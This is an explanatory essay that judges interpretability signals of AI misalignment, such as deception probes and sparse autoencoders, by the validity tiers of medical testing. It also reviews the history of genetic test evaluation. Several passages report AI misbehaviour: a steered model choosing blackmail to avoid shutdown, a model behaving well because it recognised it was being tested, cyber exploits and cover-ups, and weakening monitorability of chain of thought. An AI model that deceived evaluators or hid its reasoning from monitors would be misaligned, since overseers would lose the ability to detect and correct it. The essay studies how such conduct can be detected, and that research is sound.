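# Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility as tests of interpretability signals of misalignment

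## What is being validated, and why would a commitment depend on it?

Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility are three standards for judging medical diagnostic tests. A test has analytical validity if it accurately and repeatably measures what it claims to measure, such as a particular gene variant. It has clinical validity if the result tracks the disease. It has clinical utility if patients fare better when doctors act on the result than they would without it. Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model, as opposed to what the model writes or does. Some of its methods now produce readings that researchers offer as evidence of misalignment, which means, roughly, that a model is pursuing something its developers would reject. These readings are a kind of test result, so the medical standards can be used to ask how much to rely on them.

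In an invented case, a company runs a coding agent on its own servers overnight. A monitoring program reads the numbers inside the model and computes a score for deception at each step. While the agent is writing a routine summary of its changes, the score crosses the alarm threshold. The next morning, an engineer checks the log and finds that the summary is accurate, the tests the agent reported as passing do pass, and its written reasoning is unremarkable. The company had promised to withdraw any model from internal use if there was evidence that it was misaligned. Must it withdraw this one?

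The wording of the promise doesn't settle whether it covers this alarm. Whoever drafted it may have been thinking only of a model caught misbehaving, or may have meant to include alarms like this one. Before anyone can argue about the wording, they need to know what the alarm is evidence of, which depends on how the monitor works.

### Three ways to read activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The model's layers update these vectors in turn, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations at that point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that activations carry rich information about the model's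 computations but mean nothing to a human reader. An interpretability signal is a reading that someone takes from activations and offers as evidence about the model.

The monitor in the invented case is a linear probe, the simplest of the methods. Researchers gather examples with known labels, often by instructing a model to answer honestly and then giving it a matching instruction to lie. They record the activation vector *h* for each example and look for a weight vector *w* that makes the product *w·h* (each number multiplied by its weight, then added up) high on the deceptive examples and low on the honest ones. Logistic regression is the standard way to fit *w*. The "mass-mean" probe, one of the baselines in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), instead sets *w* to the average deceptive vector minus the average honest one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold someone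 has chosen. The probe takes very little computation compared with running the model, so a developer can use it at every step.

A deception probe detects whatever separated the two sets of examples it was trained on, which may not be deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, and it describes such probes firing on answers that contain no deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains a more elaborate probe that uses all layers and token positions together, aiming to detect deception that the model never puts into words.

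A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, each *f* is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any given *h*. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and name them afterwards, mostly by looking at the passages that activate each one most strongly. These names can mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), examined several features that all appeared to concern desperation. They "steered" Claude Haiku 4.5 with each feature, adding its direction to the activations, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Steering with one feature made the model switch from refusing to blackmailing.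 The others had no such effect, and their connections inside the model suggested that they concerned talk about desperation. The group calls the result preliminary, but it suggests that an alarm built on one of the other features would have detected desperation as a topic of conversation.

Sparse autoencoders have lost some of their standing as detectors. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind expected probes built on sparse features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. They still rate sparse autoencoders highly for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

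A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a sentence or more of ordinary text. It uses two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair together with reinforcement learning and reward it for accurate reconstruction. This training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The descriptions still read as plausible interpretations, and during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. How far one can rely on such descriptions is a separate question about measurement.

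### Misalignment, and promises about it

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers did not intend and would reject. The definition includes means because a model with no aim beyond its assigned task can still break into a stranger's server to finish it. Strategic deception is narrower, and refers to a model's systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about an outcome.

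Deception and misalignment overlap, but either can occur without the other. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), a statement of where Anthropic's interpretability research is heading, cites incidents that include cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. A cover-up is deceptive, but an exploit needn't involve lying to anybody. A model that bluffs in a card game at the user's request is being strategically deceptive with its developer's full approval. So even a perfect deception detector would miss some misalignment and flag some innocent conduct, and the engineer in the invented case would need a further argument to conclude that a deceptive model is misaligned.

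A binding commitment is a developer's promise, enforceable by contract, law or an outside body, to take a stated action when a stated condition, the trigger, is met. If nobody outside the company can hold it to its promise about withdrawing models, the promise is only a policy, and the company can treat a doubtful reading as a lead to investigate. Staff can rerun the task, read more logs, and drop the matter.

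Under a binding commitment, a probe's reading may itself create the developer's duty to act, which makes both false alarms and missed cases more harmful. A false alarm takes a sound model out of service, and a developer that has been through this twice will look for a way out of the commitment. A missed case may be worse, because the developer can cite the probe's negative result as reassurance. If nobody has agreed beforehand how good the test is, people will argue about it just after an alarm, when the developer has the most to lose and knows far more about the probe than anyone who might object. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence of misalignment will probably have to be behavioural anyway to persuade people beyond the specialists.

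### Why developers want internal evidence now

Behaviour is easier to agree on, but developers have grown less sure that they can learn what they need from it. Most monitoring today is "black-box", meaning that a second model or a person reads the agent's actions and the chain of thought it writes while working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose signatories came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, recommended such monitoring but warned that the opportunity for it might be fragile.

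By December 2026 there were signs of the decline it had warned about. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the institute that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

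A related problem with behavioural tests is that a model may behave well because it is being tested. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through its existing alignment tests, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate was roughly 8%. The 8% should be treated with some caution because intervening on activations can have side effects, which Nanda and colleagues name as a core difficulty of such work. But the 0% was plainly no guide to how the model would act elsewhere, and researchers needed access to its internals to show this.

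Developers have responded by adding "white-box" monitors, which read activations directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. At Anthropic, Lindsey sees growing urgency in improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors, but the update says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neither company relies on the signal alone. A first layer that only passes cases upward can raise many false alarms and waste only some computing and reviewers' time, but a false alarm from a trigger that obliges a company to withdraw a model would take the model out of use.

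### The tiers applied to the alarm

The overnight alarm is analytically valid if its score accurately and repeatably measures a representation of deception inside the model. The engineer could first replay the log and check that the score comes out the same. A harder check would be to reword the summary without changing its meaning. If the alarm disappears, the probe was probably responding to phrasing.

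A probe has clinical validity if models that set it off really are misaligned more often than models that don't. Testing this requires a reference standard, an independent method of deciding whether a case truly has the condition. In medicine, this may be a biopsy. For misalignment, researchers usually substitute a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. It is an open question whether a probe that works on a model organism also works on a model that wasn't deliberately given such a behaviour.

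An alarm has clinical utility if acting on it makes things safer than having no alarm. Withdrawing the model might prevent a disaster. It might also lead the company's engineers to return to an older model that behaves worse and has no probe, or to retrain the withdrawn model until the probe stops firing, even though whatever triggered it remains.

No published work appears to apply this whole scheme to interpretability, though some come near it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives five criteria (faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability), and *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which concerns AI outputs, separates reliable scoring from valid scoring. The closest is *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026), which proposes five tiers for grading interpretation methods. The tiers start with whether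 an interpretation reflects the system's actual decision-making, and the top tier requires people to act on the interpretation and confirm a good outcome. However, the paper's full worked example is a method for finding gene interactions, and a failed prediction about genes doesn't oblige anyone to withdraw a product. Linking the medical tiers to misalignment requires putting separate literatures side by side.

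### Counting right and wrong alarms

Four measures of accuracy recur in all of these literatures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

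*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, supplies realistic figures. Its linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 56.8% of the true cases. Imagine 10,000 cases, of which 100 are deceptive, and give the monitor those rates:

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
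| Alarm | 57 | 198 | 255 |
| No alarm | 43 | 9,702 | 9,745 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 57 out of 255, or about 22%, so more than three in four alarms are false even though the detector's AUROC looks close to perfect. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many too lax to use, and does not account for how rare the condition is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were deceptive, about 76% of the same probe's alarms at the same threshold would be correct.

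A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe in *AgentDecept* detected only 18.9% of true cases. Applied to the table, those rates would give 19 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of 16%. The stricter threshold would halve the false alarms but also remove two thirds of the correct ones.

Even these figures overstate how well a monitor like the one in the invented case would perform. *AgentDecept* counts catches per run of the agent but false alarms per turn, a single step within a run, so the probe has forty chances to raise a false alarm in an innocent run of forty steps. The activations also came from a different model. The benchmark replayed records of Gemini agents through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's 27th layer, so the probe picked up what a model reading the transcript represents about falsification.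 A company that wants to know whether its own agent is lying needs that agent's activations. To fill in the table's bottom row, it also needs an estimate of how many of the agent's runs are deceptive.

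## How did medicine come to separate the three tiers?

Genetic testing led medicine to separate the three tiers, because laboratories could often read a gene correctly long before anyone knew what the result meant for the patient. In 2000 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing, a panel that advised the US health secretary, asked for public comment on a scheme for deciding how much review each genetic test needed. *Introduction to ACCE*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), credits the committee with the terminology and traces the evaluation method to a 1989 paper by Nicholas Wald and Howard Cuckle on how to report assessments of screening tests.

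The ACCE project turned those terms into a procedure. The Foundation for Blood Research ran it from 2000 to 2004 under an agreement with the CDC, and the name stands for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. Reviewers work through 44 questions. The first seven define the disorder, the setting and the type of testing, and reviewers must answer them before the evaluation starts. Ten questions then cover analytical validity, eight clinical validity, sixteen clinical utility, and three the ethical, legal and social implications.

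One question about analytical validity is "How often is the test positive when a mutation is present?", and the corresponding question about clinical validity is "How often is the test positive when the disorder is present?" The answers can differ greatly, as they do for breast cancer. Palomaki, McClain and Haddow (2005), in *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests*, estimated that 1 woman in 380 carries a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene, that 55% of carriers develop breast cancer by age 70, and that 9.7% of all women do. Carriers therefore account for (1/380 × 0.55) ÷ 0.097, or about 1.5%, of breast cancers. A laboratory that never misread either gene would still get a negative result for more than 98 in 100 women with breast cancer, although a positive result would mean a much higher risk than average.

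The project's review of cystic fibrosis screening, which looks for couples in which both partners carry a mutation, found a different gap. Laboratories correctly identified about 98% of samples with a mutation and 99.7% of samples without one. But the recommended panel of mutations would detect 78% of non-Hispanic white carrier couples and only 42% of African American ones. Palomaki and colleagues reported that both the methods and the data needed to judge the screening's utility for families were lacking. Professional bodies had introduced the screening in 2001, before the full review.

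ACCE's designers meant it to supply evidence and leave recommendations to others. Its reviews were expensive and hard to digest. In late 2004 the CDC launched a successor, Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP). Its independent working group took over many of ACCE's questions, but it also recommended for or against each test or found the evidence insufficient. *The Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP) initiative* (Teutsch, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes its methods. EGAPP had no regulatory authority, so doctors and insurers could ignore its recommendations.

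### Finer divisions

In 1991, Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury had already proposed a six-level hierarchy for evaluating medical tests of every kind. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017), a US expert committee's comparison of evaluation methods, matches these levels to ACCE roughly as follows.

| Level | Question | Nearest ACCE category |
|---|---|---|
| Technical efficacy | Does the test measure accurately and reliably in the laboratory? | Analytical validity |
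| Diagnostic accuracy | Does the result separate patients with the disorder from those without it? | Clinical validity |
| Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease? | Clinical utility |
| Therapeutic efficacy | Does the result change the treatment? | Clinical utility |
| Patient outcome | Do tested patients fare better than similar untested ones? | Clinical utility |
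| Societal efficacy | Is the test worthwhile for the health system or society? | Ethical, legal and social implications |

The extra levels matter because a result can change a doctor's mind, and even the prescription, without making the patient any better off. Fryback and Thornbury recommended taking the levels in order. A test that fails in the laboratory doesn't need a study in patients. They thought randomised trials were most needed for tests that are risky, expensive or widely used. The hierarchy has no formal procedure for grading evidence, but EGAPP's methods do.

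In *Moving beyond ACCE*, a paper for the UK Genetic Testing Network, Burke and Zimmern (2007) criticised ACCE's categories as too loose. They began by separating an assay from a test. An assay is a laboratory method for detecting something in a sample. It becomes a genetic test only when someone uses it to look for a particular genotype for a particular disease, population and purpose. Analytical validity is a property of the assay, while clinical validity and utility also depend on the genotype, disease, population and purpose. In the cystic fibrosis figures, for example, the same assay had different sensitivities for white and African American couples.

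Burke and Zimmern also argued that people use "clinical validity" for two things. One is evidence that a gene variant is associated with a disease, which epidemiologists can establish without evaluating any test. The other is test performance, such as sensitivity and predictive value, which requires a reference standard and a defined group of people with and without the disease. For example, BRCA mutations are very strongly associated with breast cancer, but testing for them has a sensitivity of 1.5% for the disease. Burke and Zimmern thought regulators were especially prone to confusing the two, because a requirement that a test be "clinically effective" could mean either.

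Their framework is also limited because reviewers can calculate sensitivity and specificity only for a "closed" assay, which looks for abnormalities listed in advance. An "open-ended" assay, such as a scan of all the chromosomes for anything unusual, may find an abnormality nobody has described before. Reviewers then have to rely on plausibility, for example by checking whether a healthy parent carries the same abnormality.

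For clinical utility, Burke and Zimmern wanted evaluators to state a test's purpose first. They proposed eight dimensions of quality, four about the purpose (legitimacy, efficacy, effectiveness and appropriateness) and four about delivery (acceptability, efficiency, optimality and equity). Their example of an invented gene, BALD1, shows why accuracy isn't enough. A test for it might predict baldness well and identify people who would benefit from treatment, but a health service could still reasonably refuse to pay, because baldness is a normal physical state. They conceded that most tests would never get the full evaluation, and suggested a lighter one for rare disorders.

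### Tests that stopped partway

Genetic testing to guide antidepressant treatment is a clear example of a test that measured well but predicted poorly. Two liver enzymes in the cytochrome P450 (CYP450) family, CYP2D6 and CYP2C19, help break down SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Some people inherit gene variants that leave one of these enzymes inactive, and others have extra gene copies that make it work unusually fast. Doctors choose SSRIs largely by trial and error. Only 50–60% of patients improve, and about another 12–15% stop because of side effects, so a genetic test that picked the right drug or dose at the start would be valuable.

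The EGAPP Working Group published its conclusion on this use in December 2007. It drew on an evidence review by Matchar, Thakur and colleagues, *Testing for cytochrome P450 polymorphisms in adults with non-psychotic depression*, which narrowed 1,200 abstracts to 37 articles. For the common variants, the assays had an analytic sensitivity of 94% to 100% and a specificity of 100%, although only three sources compared the assays with DNA sequencing, the gold standard.

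The case for testing failed on clinical validity. When healthy volunteers took a single dose, those with inactive enzyme genes cleared the drug more slowly, as the theory predicted. Among 11 studies of patients on steady doses, some found a link between genotype and blood level and others didn't. Only five studies looked at whether patients got better, and their results also conflicted. One found that blood levels varied with genotype but didn't predict response. No study had used the test to choose a drug or dose and then followed the patients. The group found insufficient evidence for or against testing, and discouraged it until there were further trials.

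*Precision medicine decision-making under pharmacogenomics in nursing*, a 2026 review, describes a large cohort in which patients on the SSRI escitalopram were more likely to switch drugs early if their CYP2C19 enzyme was unusually fast or inactive. Dosing guidelines now recommend adjustments for some genotypes. However, *Exploring the role of drug-metabolising enzymes in antidepressant side effects*, which drew on an 868-patient study, found that genotype did not predict patients' total burden of side effects. The cohort result strengthens the evidence for clinical validity for one enzyme and one group of drugs. Showing clinical utility would take more evidence, because a patient who switches early has not necessarily done worse than one whose doctor knew the genotype in advance.

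Testing for factor V Leiden, an inherited variant that makes blood clots in the veins more likely, met the first two tiers but failed on clinical utility. In 2011 the EGAPP Working Group reported adequate evidence that laboratories detect the variant accurately, and convincing evidence that it predicts clots. Patients who have had one unexplained clot and carry a single copy have 1.56 times the odds of another, and those with two copies have 2.65 times the odds. Among patients' relatives, the odds of a clot are 3.49 times as high with one copy and 17.84 times as high with two, compared with relatives who don't carry the variant.

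The group still recommended against routine testing. Patients who have had an unexplained clot benefit about equally from longer treatment with blood thinners whether or not they carry the variant, so the result shouldn't change their treatment. Nobody had run a trial of preventive treatment in healthy relatives. Their absolute risk of a first clot is low even if they carry the variant, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so acting on a positive result might do net harm. The group left open whether finding relatives with two copies of the variant could be useful.

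Neuroblastoma screening shows what can go wrong when doctors do act on a test result. Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer of nerve cells, and 75% to 90% of these tumours release substances that a urine test can measure. The test isn't genetic, but it raises the same questions. Japan began local screening in the 1970s and a national programme in the mid-1980s, and reported better survival among the children whose tumours screening found. Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* explains that such figures can mislead because survival is counted from diagnosis, so a child diagnosed earlier can appear to survive longer without living any longer.

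Researchers in Quebec and Germany therefore compared whole populations. Woods, Tuchman and colleagues, in *A population-based study of the usefulness of screening for neuroblastoma*, followed all 476,603 children born in Quebec over five years, whose parents could have them tested at three weeks and six months. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, an evidence summary for doctors, reports that 92% took part. Infants in Quebec had about three times the expected rate of early-stage disease, while the rate in unscreened Ontario and Minnesota was close to expected. Advanced disease in older children did not fall, suggesting that screening had not caught dangerous tumours early. After about eight years, the death rate from neuroblastoma was 1.11 times Ontario's, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.92.

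The larger German trial, reported in *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002), offered the test to 2,581,188 children in six of the country's sixteen states and used 2,117,600 children in the other states as controls. The test found tumours in 149 of the 1,475,773 children screened, and 3 of those 149 died. Another 55 children tested negative but were later diagnosed with the disease, and 14 of them died. The test mostly found tumours that don't kill. Neuroblastoma killed 1.3 per 100,000 screened children and 1.2 per 100,000 controls.

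Schilling and colleagues estimated that screening overdiagnosed 7 in every 100,000 children, finding tumours that would never have needed earlier treatment. At that rate, roughly 100 of the 149 detected cancers were overdiagnoses, and those children faced surgery or chemotherapy without benefit. Screening also produced false positives. The National Cancer Institute puts specificity at about 99.9% for the better assays, but the disease is so rare that only 52% of positive results in Quebec and 8.4% in Germany were correct.

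Neither study assigned children at random, and a Japanese study did find fewer deaths among children born during the screening years, 2.83 to 3.90 per 100,000 births against 5.38 before screening, though better treatment may explain some or all of the fall. After Japan stopped screening in 2003, diagnoses in infants dropped sharply and deaths did not rise. The United States and Canada had waited for the trials. HealthDay (2005) reported a Canadian estimate that waiting had spared more than 9,200 children unnecessary treatment and saved $574.1 million.

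### Inferring utility from linked studies

The National Academies committee's gold standard for clinical utility is a trial that randomly assigns patients to testing or no testing. Few genetic tests have had one. When no trial exists, EGAPP's reviewers build what they call a chain of evidence, combining separate bodies of research that each cover part of the link between the test and the patient's health.

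The links follow the tiers. The last link requires that doctors or patients act differently once they have the result, and that the change brings more benefit than harm. Reviewers grade the evidence for each link as convincing, adequate or inadequate, then rate their certainty about the net benefit as high, moderate or low. A low rating means future studies are likely to change the conclusion. Teutsch and colleagues warn in particular about early studies that compare people known to have a disorder with people known not to have it. Such studies can establish proof of concept, but doctors also see patients whose cases are doubtful.

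Evidence supported each link in the chain for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of colorectal cancer, though no single trial had followed the whole path. EGAPP found in 2009 that testing patients with newly diagnosed colorectal cancer could identify those with the syndrome. It also found adequate evidence that their relatives then came forward for testing, that relatives who tested positive kept up better with recommended check-ups, and that routine colonoscopy prevented colon cancer. The benefit went to the relatives, so a review limited to the patients would have missed it.

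The failed tests show how a chain can break. In CYP450 testing, one link held for a single dose in a healthy volunteer, but reviewers needed it to hold under different conditions. The EGAPP Working Group noted that some SSRIs inhibit the enzymes that break them down, which is a plausible reason why genotype might matter less after weeks of treatment. With factor V Leiden, the prediction was sound but did not change the best treatment. Teutsch and colleagues describe a related failure with a hypothetical test that accurately predicts a serious drug reaction. If doctors already diagnose and treat the reaction in routine care, and nobody has shown that the test improves on this, the verdict is insufficient evidence.

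Neuroblastoma is the most troubling case because every link in the chain of evidence looked good. The urine test detected tumours early, and children with early-stage tumours usually survived. The mistake was to assume that these early tumours were the same ones that would later have become deadly. No single link covered that assumption, so grading each link more strictly might not have exposed the mistake. Comparing whole populations did. A chain of evidence is therefore weakest for a test that finds cases that would otherwise have gone undetected, because doctors' knowledge of treatment comes from the patients they were already finding.

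For rare disorders, there may be no studies of some links. In such cases, the National Academies committee was willing to count other benefits, such as ending a family's long search for a diagnosis or informing a decision about having children. It also added "personal utility" to the Fryback–Thornbury levels, to cover information that matters to a person even if no treatment follows.

### Who requires which tier

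In the United States, different bodies assess different tiers. Laboratories need federal certification under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which covers whether their measurements are correct. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses the analytical validity and, to some extent, the clinical validity of test kits that manufacturers sell. Insurers and guideline panels assess whether patients benefit.

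Roche's AmpliChip was the first CYP450 genotyping kit that the FDA approved. The agency reviewed its technical performance extensively and its clinical validity in a limited way, but did not evaluate its clinical utility. Roche's product monograph still described the genotyping as useful for individualising treatment with many drugs, including SSRIs. The EGAPP Working Group read 18 articles that the monograph cited on genotype and metabolism and found that none had data on SSRI metabolism.

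Most genetic tests don't go through that much review. For decades the FDA largely chose not to regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in regulation over four years. Trade and professional groups sued, and on March 31, 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck the rule down. The court held that these tests are professional services and that the FDA's authority over medical devices doesn't cover them. The agency withdrew the rule that September. A laboratory can therefore still offer a genetic test without any federal agency reviewing whether the result predicts a disease.

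Payers start with a test's purpose rather than its analytical validity. A framework from McMaster University for public insurance in Ontario, which the National Academies committee admired for its detail, begins with whether that purpose is clear and worthwhile. If it isn't, the test should be neither paid for nor evaluated further. Three of the framework's six criteria concern cost or demand. Felix Frueh and Bruce Quinn, who wrote in 2014 about how test developers and insurers misunderstand each other, thought the terms "clinical validity" and "clinical utility" gave developers too little guidance. They proposed six plain questions instead, including "Can we act on the information provided by the test?" and a separate question about whether anyone will act on it.

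Tests can stay in use after a panel declines to recommend them. *Genomic Testing For Venous Thromboembolism* (2012), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, also advised against routine factor V Leiden testing of healthy relatives. Yet *Venous thromboembolism laboratory testing* (2025), a technical standard of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, still lists the test among the most common referrals to clinical genetics laboratories, though some of those referrals will be for uses the panels never ruled out. A workgroup of the American Psychiatric Association concluded that the evidence didn't support widespread use of antidepressant testing, but Psychiatric News (2024) reported that the tests remained popular despite this and other warnings.

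Some bodies that evaluate or pay for tests have looked for options between accepting a promising test and rejecting it. EGAPP could add "encouraging" to a finding of insufficient evidence, which meant either that the test was likely to qualify after further study or that limited use was reasonable in the meantime. The McMaster framework allows a payer to cover a test on conditions, such as periodic review of the evidence. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has a version called coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for a treatment or test while patients take part in a study that collects the missing data. In 2009 it agreed to pay for genetic testing to guide doses of the blood thinner warfarin, but only for patients in a randomised trial. In 2013 a large European trial found that such testing improved control of clotting, but a large American trial found no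 improvement.

That result left the question of warfarin testing open, but the condition had limited the cost of being wrong because Medicare had not committed to paying for everyone. A developer whose commitment depends on an interpretability signal will likewise have to decide how much evidence to demand before it must act on the signal.

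## Does the method reliably measure an internal feature?

A laboratory can check its test for a CYP2D6 variant against DNA sequencing, but nobody has an equivalent check for a model's representation of deception. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a framework for judging claims about AI systems, distinguishes a criterion, which people can observe directly, from a construct, which they can't. A gene variant is close to a criterion, and "a representation of deception" is a construct. Evidence that a method measures a construct has to be indirect. It comes from checking whether the method agrees with other measures of the same thing and distinguishes between things that ought to be distinct.

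Indirect evidence can still be strong, and most of a laboratory's checks carry over to readings from activations.

| Check | Gene test | Interpretability signal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same sample gives the same result twice | The same activations give the same reading twice |
| Reproducibility | Another laboratory gets the same result | Another random seed, training sample, layer or team arrives at the same feature |
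| Known positives | The test flags samples that carry the variant | The reading appears when researchers know the feature is there |
| Lookalikes | The test ignores a similar but harmless sequence | The reading stays low on a lie spoken by a character in a play |
| Range | The result holds for poor or unusual samples | The reading holds for long transcripts and unfamiliar prompts |

Probes and sparse autoencoders pass the repeatability check almost automatically because both are fixed calculations. A natural language autoencoder generates text partly at random, so two runs on the same activation can produce different descriptions. Reproducibility is harder to achieve than repeatability for all three methods.

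### Features that depend on the seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the features belonged to the model under study, two training runs that differed only in the seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) checked this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Each run lists its features in an arbitrary order, so they first used an algorithm to pair the features of the two runs one to one as closely as possible. They then counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, meaning the two directions are within about 46 degrees of each other. Two random directions would rarely meet this threshold, because in a space of several hundred dimensions they are nearly always close to perpendicular.

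Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features trained on the small open model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had convincing explanations. One run contained a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor who found a feature for concealment in one dictionary might therefore not find it in another.

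Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that each feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Roughly half the features came back in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of words and punctuation. With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

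The unstable features weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, though each run divided it differently. Monitoring the whole region might therefore give a more reproducible alarm than monitoring a single feature, but nobody in these studies built such an alarm.

The gap between 30% and 75% is probably due partly to dictionary size. The GPT-2 dictionaries had about 16,000 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a frontier model with a very large dictionary. Stability also depends on how many features an autoencoder may use for each token, which Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. With 64 active features per token, 64% of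 features were stable across three seeds. Stability fell to 56% with 128 active features and to 3% with 256, partly because most of the dictionary had nearly stopped responding to anything.

A developer could hardly train 96 autoencoders for every model it audits. Lim and colleagues found a check that needs less compute. They used a simple classifier to predict which features would recur from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how close a feature's neighbours were in the dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Their models were tiny, so the result needs repeating at a larger scale.

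In the main experiments of all three studies, every run used the same data in the same order. This isolates the effect of the seed, but it also makes agreement easier, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. A second team would probably use different text and might get lower agreement than any of these figures.

As a negative control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders with different random seeds on a GPT-2 whose weights were random. Automatic tools still wrote high-scoring explanations for the features, but almost none of the features recurred across seeds. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature exists, and recurrence is better evidence.

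### What the probe has learned

A probe has a different weakness. An activation vector may have 4,096 numbers, and researchers often have only a few hundred labelled examples. With so much room, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels at all, including meaningless ones. Testing the probe on fresh examples guards against some of this. Hewitt and Liang proposed a further guard in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each input a random label and keeps that assignment fixed. The researchers train the same kind of probe on the random labels and compare:

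selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

If a probe does well on both the real labels and randomly assigned ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model, because the probe could have learned the labels by itself. If it does well only on the real labels, the activations probably contain the information. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when identifying parts of speech, meaning that their accuracy dropped more on random labels. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

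In a clean case the control works as intended. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied models on simple formal tasks, including parity, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%. The control can also show that information is missing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) studied models that process images and text, using probes for the answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes' selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the model's processing and below 10 at another. The paper concluded that the activations at the second position carried nothing specific to the answer.

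Selectivity has a theoretical problem, though, because it assumes that accuracy on a random task depends only on the probe, not on the activations it works from. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. The score therefore depends partly on the model, and comparing selectivity between two models or two kinds of probe can mislead.

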